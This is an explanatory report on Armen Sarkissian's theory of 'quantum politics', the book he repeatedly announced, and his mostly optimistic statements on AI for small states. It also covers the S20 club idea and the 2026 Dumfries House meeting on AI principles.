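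The scholar James Der Derian takes a more cautious approach in Project Q, which includes a film about how quantum technologies may affect peace and security. One endorser quoted on the page of the film's distributor, Docuseek, complains that many students of world politics still rely on 19th-century physics. Sarkissian would agree, but quantum computers could change security whether or not people behave like quantum particles.

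### How the idea was received

The press mostly treated quantum politics as an interesting idea from an unusual president. The Financial Times published a column on it in 2018, after delegates at the UN General Assembly had laughed at Donald Trump. According to Panorama.am's *The Financial Times discusses the essence of “quantum politics” with Armenia’s president*, the column suggested studying Trump instead of sneering at him, because he might be one of the first leaders to grasp quantum politics. He bypassed institutions and gave his own version of reality to 54.7 million Twitter followers.

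The column also quoted Jim Al-Khalili, a physicist at the University of Surrey. He doubted the parallels between quantum theory and politics but agreed with Sarkissian that the world was becoming too complex to manage easily. Al-Khalili has no general objection to applying quantum physics to new fields. He co-wrote *Life on the Edge*, a book about quantum effects in living things, and Sarkissian wrote in his 2020 essay that he was reading it.

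The newspaper's later pieces were friendlier and more personal. The 2019 interview was a "Lunch with the FT" profile, and the question about 1917 was its only real challenge to the theory. An editor invited Sarkissian to write the 2020 essay, which appeared in the Life section and covered Bach and apricots as well as politics.

RT, the Russian state broadcaster, interviewed Sarkissian in May 2019. The programme's description, *Relativity of politics* (2019), includes the question of how thinking of voters as both particles and waves might help to explain Brexit and Trump. In physics, an electron can pass through two slits like a wave and then hit a screen at one point like a particle. A voter might similarly have several leanings and then cast one vote, but pollsters already handle this by asking people how likely they are to change their minds.

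The term "quantum" became vaguer as others took it up. A columnist in the South China Morning Post applied it to Trump's habit of discarding staff and reversing policies without warning, where it means little more than "erratic". Sarkissian himself used it for pandemics, terrorism, revolutions and daily opinion on Facebook, a range so wide that the term does not explain much about any of them.

Sarkissian reports a warmer reception from Henry Kissinger and Nye. He told his UCLA audience that he had spent hours discussing quantum politics with Kissinger, and that Nye had joked about a "Sarkissian Boson" that would hold soft and hard power together. Both men had died by the time of the talk, and the written endorsement he mentioned from Kissinger was for Sarkissian's book on small states.

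### Whether ordinary law can regulate the virtual world

In Munich, Sarkissian said the first step was to think about how to regulate the virtual world. He said he had some ideas but would not present them because they "might seem ridiculous even to politicians". He also argued that any classical solution would be inefficient until people had defined the rules of the game for a quantum world.

Sarkissian had been arguing for more than a year that politics needed new rules. In Abu Dhabi he had said that if risks are quantum, "their solutions must also be quantum", and told his listeners to be creative. His one detailed proposal in Munich was to let countries plant trees instead of repaying debt, which is an ordinary agreement between a borrower and a lender. In Bologna, twenty months later, he ended by saying that it was time for questions and answers, but he offered mostly questions. A speaker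 may reasonably raise a problem without solving it, and as president of Armenia he had no power to regulate Facebook.

Meanwhile, legislatures had started to write rules without any new theory. Even in February 2020, the virtual world was less lawless than he claimed. A 2017 law in Germany, where he was speaking, required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint.

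The European Union's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, is a better test because it deals with several of his worries. It covers online services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there must assess and reduce the risks they create for elections and public debate, including those from fake accounts. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

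The act avoids the problem of borders by regulating the platform instead of the user. Because Facebook does business in Europe, the EU can require it to deal with the fake accounts that comment alongside the man in Pasadena, without having to find him.

In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, its first fine under the act. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were genuine. It also faulted the platform's advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. A classical institution had used a classical law to penalise an American company, partly for making it hard to know who was speaking online, which was close to Sarkissian's complaint about the comments on tax.

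The case also gives him some support. The Commission took two years to reach its decision, while a rumour spreads on X in hours, and it was still investigating how the platform dealt with manipulation. The EU has about 450 million people, and few platforms could afford to leave. Armenia has about 3 million, and a company might prefer to ignore its rules or withdraw. This suggests that a small state lacks bargaining power more than it lacks new concepts. Such a state could copy the EU's rules, or join with other countries to enforce them.

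When Sarkissian did propose remedies, they relied on the classical tools of citizenship law, a treaty and a constitutional amendment. He said at UCLA that Armenians abroad should become citizens and keep money in Armenian banks, in return for tax advantages or under a double-taxation treaty with the United States. He also wanted to change the constitution so that successful Armenians abroad could become ministers without first giving up their other passports and living in Armenia for years. These proposals would make the man in Pasadena a member of the political community rather than an outside commentator.

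### The book that kept moving

Sarkissian may have been saving the details for his book. In Abu Dhabi in January 2019, he said he would finish it soon and publish it that spring as "Quantum Behavior of Global Risks". NEWS.am reported that he was still promising the book under that title "soon" when he spoke to the magazine Monocle at STARMUS, a science festival in Switzerland. At Davos in January 2020, the book was 600 pages long and still due soon, according to the Office of the President of Armenia's *President Armen Sarkissians speach in Davos* (2020).

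In August 2020 Sarkissian wrote in the Financial Times that he was still working on a book called *A Quantum World* with his son Hayk, who was sending him drafts of new chapters. In Bologna in October 2021, he said they had just finished it. In May 2025 the moderator at UCLA said that Sarkissian's book on quantum politics was due that autumn. Sarkissian said it was 400 pages long and declined to explain more because he hoped the audience would buy it.

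The book he published that autumn was instead a paperback of his earlier book on small countries, *The Small States Club*, which the London Review Bookshop's page for the book dates 9 October 2025. Two months later, *Duty and Destiny*, a long profile in the magazine of the Armenian General Benevolent Union (AGBU), discussed that book and its new edition but mentioned no quantum book. His publisher Hurst's notice for a talk at Hay, *The Theory of Quantum Politics w/ Armen Sarkissian*, advertised his "new theory of quantum politics" but promoted *The Small States Club*.

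Some biographies nevertheless list the quantum book as a finished work. Global Neighbours' *Dr. Armen Sarkissian* calls him the author of "Art of Diplomacy - Quantum Politics" but gives no publisher or date. UCLA's speaker note used the same title, although the moderator at that event described the book as forthcoming. Searches turn up no publisher's or bookseller's listing under any of these titles, so the book Sarkissian announced at Davos was probably never published.

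## What he said about artificial intelligence

Sarkissian usually spoke about artificial intelligence briefly, and nearly always as something Armenia could benefit from. The table sorts his statements into those that describe AI, present it as an opportunity, warn about it or call for rules.

| Date | Occasion | What he said about AI | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | National Academy of Sciences, Yerevan | It will be "crucial", and Armenia can compete | Description, opportunity |
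| April 2019 | WEF meeting, Jordan | Countries must use it | Opportunity |
| January 2020 | Davos | It can help countries develop and connect Armenians abroad | Opportunity |
| June 2020 | Interview with Sifted | Armenia wants to be a world hub for it | Opportunity |
| October 2021 | Armenian Summit of Minds, Dilijan | It is changing the world | Description |
| May 2025 | Lecture at UCLA | AI drones can give a small state a "huge army" | Opportunity |
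| December 2025 | Profile in AGBU's magazine | It will transform medicine | Opportunity |
| Undated, probably 2026 | Los Angeles television interview | Armenia has potential in it, and countries that do not adapt may fall behind | Opportunity, warning |

None of these statements calls for rules, and the one warning is about adopting technology too slowly.

### The academy talk

Sarkissian gave his fullest explanation of AI at a seminar for a visiting delegation from Italy's National Research Council. Armenpress covered the seminar in *‘Artificial Intelligence will be crucial’, President Sarkissian on global science*. He described AI as modern servers spread over a few hectares, running mathematics that lets the system educate itself. He said investors had spent billions of dollars on it and that these were only its first steps. His description of machine learning is fair for a general audience,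 because the system adjusts itself to data instead of relying on a programmer to write out all the rules.

He compared progress in the 21st century to a moving train on which Armenia had to find a seat. He said it could get one through its strength in mathematics, physics and the modelling of complex systems, the field in which he had once founded a university unit. He then asked whether Armenia could really compete in AI and answered, "Of course it can!"

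By Sarkissian's own description, AI takes hectares of servers and billions of dollars. If so, good mathematicians are only part of what a country needs, and he did not say who would pay for the rest.

He also disagreed with the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Innovation now came so fast and so constantly, he said, that "rapid evolution" was a better name. Ten months later, Schwab's letter called him a visionary of the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

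In his strangest remark, Sarkissian compared the world to a body full of nerve fibres and said that if someone added a little AI, it could perhaps become "a conscious being". He called this an artistic description and used it to illustrate how quickly pandemics and financial trouble now spread. He came closer here to imagining an AI with a mind of its own than in any of his other statements in the table, and he did not treat the idea as a danger.

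### A world hub for AI

In the summer of 2020, Sarkissian told the technology site Sifted in an interview that his country was "striving to make Armenia a world hub when it comes to AI" and that the state was supporting start-ups in the field (Thornhill, 2020, *Startups can re-invent the post-pandemic world, says Armenian president*).

He also expected AI to help people get better healthcare and education remotely without costing taxpayers more. Governments would have to pay upfront, and the savings would come later. He thought the pandemic would destroy many jobs and that governments should plan for new ones instead of trying to "resuscitate expiring industries". He did not discuss whether AI itself would put people out of work. The policies he recommended, such as tax incentives for start-up investors, were meant to speed up technology.

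In October 2021, Sarkissian opened the Armenian Summit of Minds in Dilijan, a conference on geopolitics and new technologies. According to Public Radio of Armenia, he said the second part of the discussions would cover how AI and biotechnologies "are going to change or are already changing our world", but did not say whether the change would be good or bad.

### After the presidency

In his lecture at UCLA on 28 May 2025, Sarkissian used AI twice to show what small states can do. He said Abu Dhabi, not the United States or Britain, had created the first university of artificial intelligence. He also said that to win a future war, a country would need drones with AI more than soldiers. A small state could afford a million of these drones, he said, and would then have a huge army.

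He asked the same question about soldiers and drones in a television interview, FOX LA's *Former Armenian President Armen Sarkissian says nations must adapt*. He said Armenia had potential in AI but that its future depended on education, which should find each child's talent and make the child competitive. The interview is undated. He was in Los Angeles for a conference on healthcare and longevity. His ATOM Institute had held two conferences on that subject by December 2025, in Singapore and London, so if this was the third, the interview is probably from 2026.

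Sarkissian originally gave the name ATOM to a technology centre in Armenia. He now uses it for a US institute that works on health and longevity. According to AGBU, he founded the institute because he believes that AI and quantum computing will transform medicine. He was already interested in the subject as president, when he discussed the use of AI in healthcare with Ara Darzi, a leading British-Armenian surgeon, as Armenpress' *Armenian President hosts Lord Ara Darzi* reported.

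Two other appearances add nothing on AI. The Milken Institute's speaker page lists him on a panel called "Can Capitalism Safeguard Democracy?", and HowTheLightGetsIn, a British festival of philosophy and music, quotes him as saying that today's challenges need quantum politics. Neither page is dated, but both mention his book *The Small States Club*, published in 2023.

### Can a small country compete?

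Sarkissian mainly argues that AI lets a small, educated country compete without a large population or natural resources. The best argument for this is that a small team can write software, and software is cheap to copy. Krisp, a company Armenian engineers founded in 2017, used a neural network to remove background noise from calls, and *Time* magazine listed it among the best inventions of 2020. Such a product depends much more on good engineers than on a giant data centre.

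A small country can also build on what others have made. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone with modest equipment can adapt them. In September 2025 the Abu Dhabi university that Sarkissian praised released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on one from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had already paid for the most expensive stage of training. A ministry in Yerevan could adapt such a model to Armenian in the same way.

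He also thinks small states move faster. He told Thornhill that Singapore had coped well with the pandemic partly because a seventh of its government staff were already working from home. In the AGBU profile he compared a small state to a lake, which becomes a swamp unless fresh water flows through it, while an ocean keeps moving by itself. The comparison explains why small states need to move quickly but doesn't explain why they would.

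Building the most powerful AI, however, takes computing power that few countries have. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The largest of these supercomputers, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. Armenia's GDP was about $26 billion in 2024. Companies have since built larger machines.

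The United Arab Emirates is Sarkissian's favourite example of a smart small state, but it needed both Abu Dhabi's oil money and American consent to take part in this race. In May 2025, about two weeks before the UCLA lecture, the United States and the Emirates announced a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would use American chips, which the Emirates could import only with Washington's permission.

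Sarkissian's answer to the first point was that resources alone do not make a country rich. He told his UCLA audience that Turkmenistan has as much gas as Qatar but is "not even close" to it in success. He is right that resources are not enough, but he would need to show that a country can succeed in AI without them.

Armenia has since tried to get some computing power of its own. In June 2025 the start-up Firebird announced a $500 million AI data centre in the country, with Nvidia chips and government support. The investment is large for Armenia but only one fourteenth of what the hardware in Colossus cost. Firebird also needed an American export licence for the chips.

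His argument about drones has a different weakness, which is that Armenia's enemies could buy them too. A million drones at $500 each, roughly the price of a simple attack drone in Ukraine, would cost $500 million. Armenia could probably afford that over several years, although drones with good AI would cost more. But in the 2020 war, while Sarkissian was president, Azerbaijan, whose economy was more than three times the size of Armenia's, used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian tanks and artillery. Cheap weapons help a small state only if it adopts them faster than its larger neighbour, which Armenia had not done by 2020.

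Sarkissian also overstated how well small states do in international rankings. At UCLA he said that eight of the ten most innovative countries were small, and the AGBU profile quotes him as saying that all ten were. The top ten of the UN-published Global Innovation Index for 2025 included the United States, China, Britain and South Korea. The other six were small, which is still impressive. But many of the index's measures are relative to population or GDP, so a high rank doesn't mean that a country can build leading AI models.

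Sarkissian is right that a small country can use AI well and build good products with it. There is much weaker evidence that such a country can compete with the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

### The small states club

Sarkissian wanted to remedy the weakness of small states by bringing them together. He spoke about small states at the Crans Montana Forum in June 2019, and publicly proposed a club for them on a visit to Israel in early 2020. In June 2020 he told Thornhill that he had discussed the club with leaders from Qatar, Abu Dhabi, Singapore, Rwanda and Montenegro, among others, and would launch it "officially soon".

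Almost five years later, at UCLA, he was still calling for small states to create the club, now called S20. AGBU reported in December 2025 that he was still working on it.

It is also unclear what the S20 would be. In his lecture he called it a "new organization", but in the discussion afterwards he said it should not be an organisation or an alliance. He wanted about twenty successful countries whose example would attract others. *The Small States Club* examines nine such countries and Armenia, which he does not consider successful. He told the audience that when he studied why Botswana had succeeded, he was not interested in whether it was a democracy.

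That would make it easy for members to exchange advice on digital services or start-ups. Norway and Qatar would find it harder to agree on when the police may use AI to identify people in a crowd. Without such agreements, the club could still be useful, but it would have little to contribute to AI rules.

Small states already have places to exchange advice. Singapore founded the Forum of Small States at the United Nations in 1992, and it has more than 100 members. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda, two of the countries Sarkissian had approached, presented an AI playbook for small states through the forum's digital programme. The S20 would be smaller and more selective, and it might get more attention from national leaders.

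The best reason for such a club may be that Armenia, which is not in the G20, could have to live with a global agreement on AI that it had no part in negotiating. This reason arose after Sarkissian asked at UCLA why there should be a G20 that represents only big, powerful states. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify an AI agreement at their summit that November, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

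### The meeting at Dumfries House

Sarkissian's most recent known appearance at a meeting on AI was in Scotland. *ՀՀ 4-րդ նախագահը ՄԹ թագավորի հրավերով մասնակցել է ԱԲ զարգացմանը նվիրված քննարկման*, published by the Armenian newspaper Aravot on 18 September 2026, reported that he had joined a discussion of AI at King Charles's invitation. The King had hosted AI leaders the day before at Dumfries House, the headquarters of his charity, and the file name of Aravot's photograph includes "Dumfries". Searches found no other report that Sarkissian attended. The British and American coverage names only a few of the guests, so his absence from it is weak evidence against Aravot's report.

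The King invited about 30 AI leaders, and a royal official said beforehand that he would listen rather than give his views (Stan, 2026, *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*). The guests included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (ABC News, 2026, *The king and AI*). Britain's AI minister and an adviser to the Pope also attended (O'Sullivan, 2026, *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence*). *King Charles Warns Against AI's Looming Implications* (Kopaleishvili, 2026) also lists the Sustainable Markets Initiative and two of the King's charities.

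The King praised what AI was doing for medicine, but said its creators were increasingly warning that it might develop "darker capacities", perhaps even to take life. He spoke of "existential dangers" if the technology fell into the wrong hands, and asked whether people did not need sufficient means of control "before it is all too late".

His guests disagreed about what to do. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had recently written that the industry might need to slow down. Huang, who had criticised that idea, told the meeting that each company should test its own products and hold back any that were not safe enough. This would work when a company notices the fault in its product, but it offers less protection if competition pushes a company to release a model early, or if a model causes harm before its release.

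Geo News' *King Charles, Andy Burnham integrate AI with Buckingham Palace* (2026) reported that the discussions led to the ten Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, which the Ditchley Foundation published on 4 December. The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and caution at the frontier as common sense, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Under them, people must stay in control of AI and share its benefits and burdens fairly. The foundation does not intend them as a system of regulation.

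Sarkissian would probably accept the first principle, because he has argued for it since 2019. His opinion of the others is unknown, as searches found no record of anything he said at the meeting or about it.

In the speeches and interviews described here, Sarkissian never warned that people could lose control of AI and never proposed a specific rule for it. That was not unusual for a head of state in 2019 or 2020. The omission was more noticeable by the time of his UCLA lecture, because two years earlier Hassabis, Amodei and hundreds of others had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At UCLA he spoke of a million AI drones only as an advantage for the country that owned them.

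The danger matters to Sarkissian's argument because a small country can use AI very cleverly and still suffer if a company in California loses control of a model. Such a country has almost no influence over how that company tests its systems. He made a similar point about cyber security in 2020, when he asked for smaller countries to join the superpowers' dialogue. He has not made that request for AI in any of these statements.
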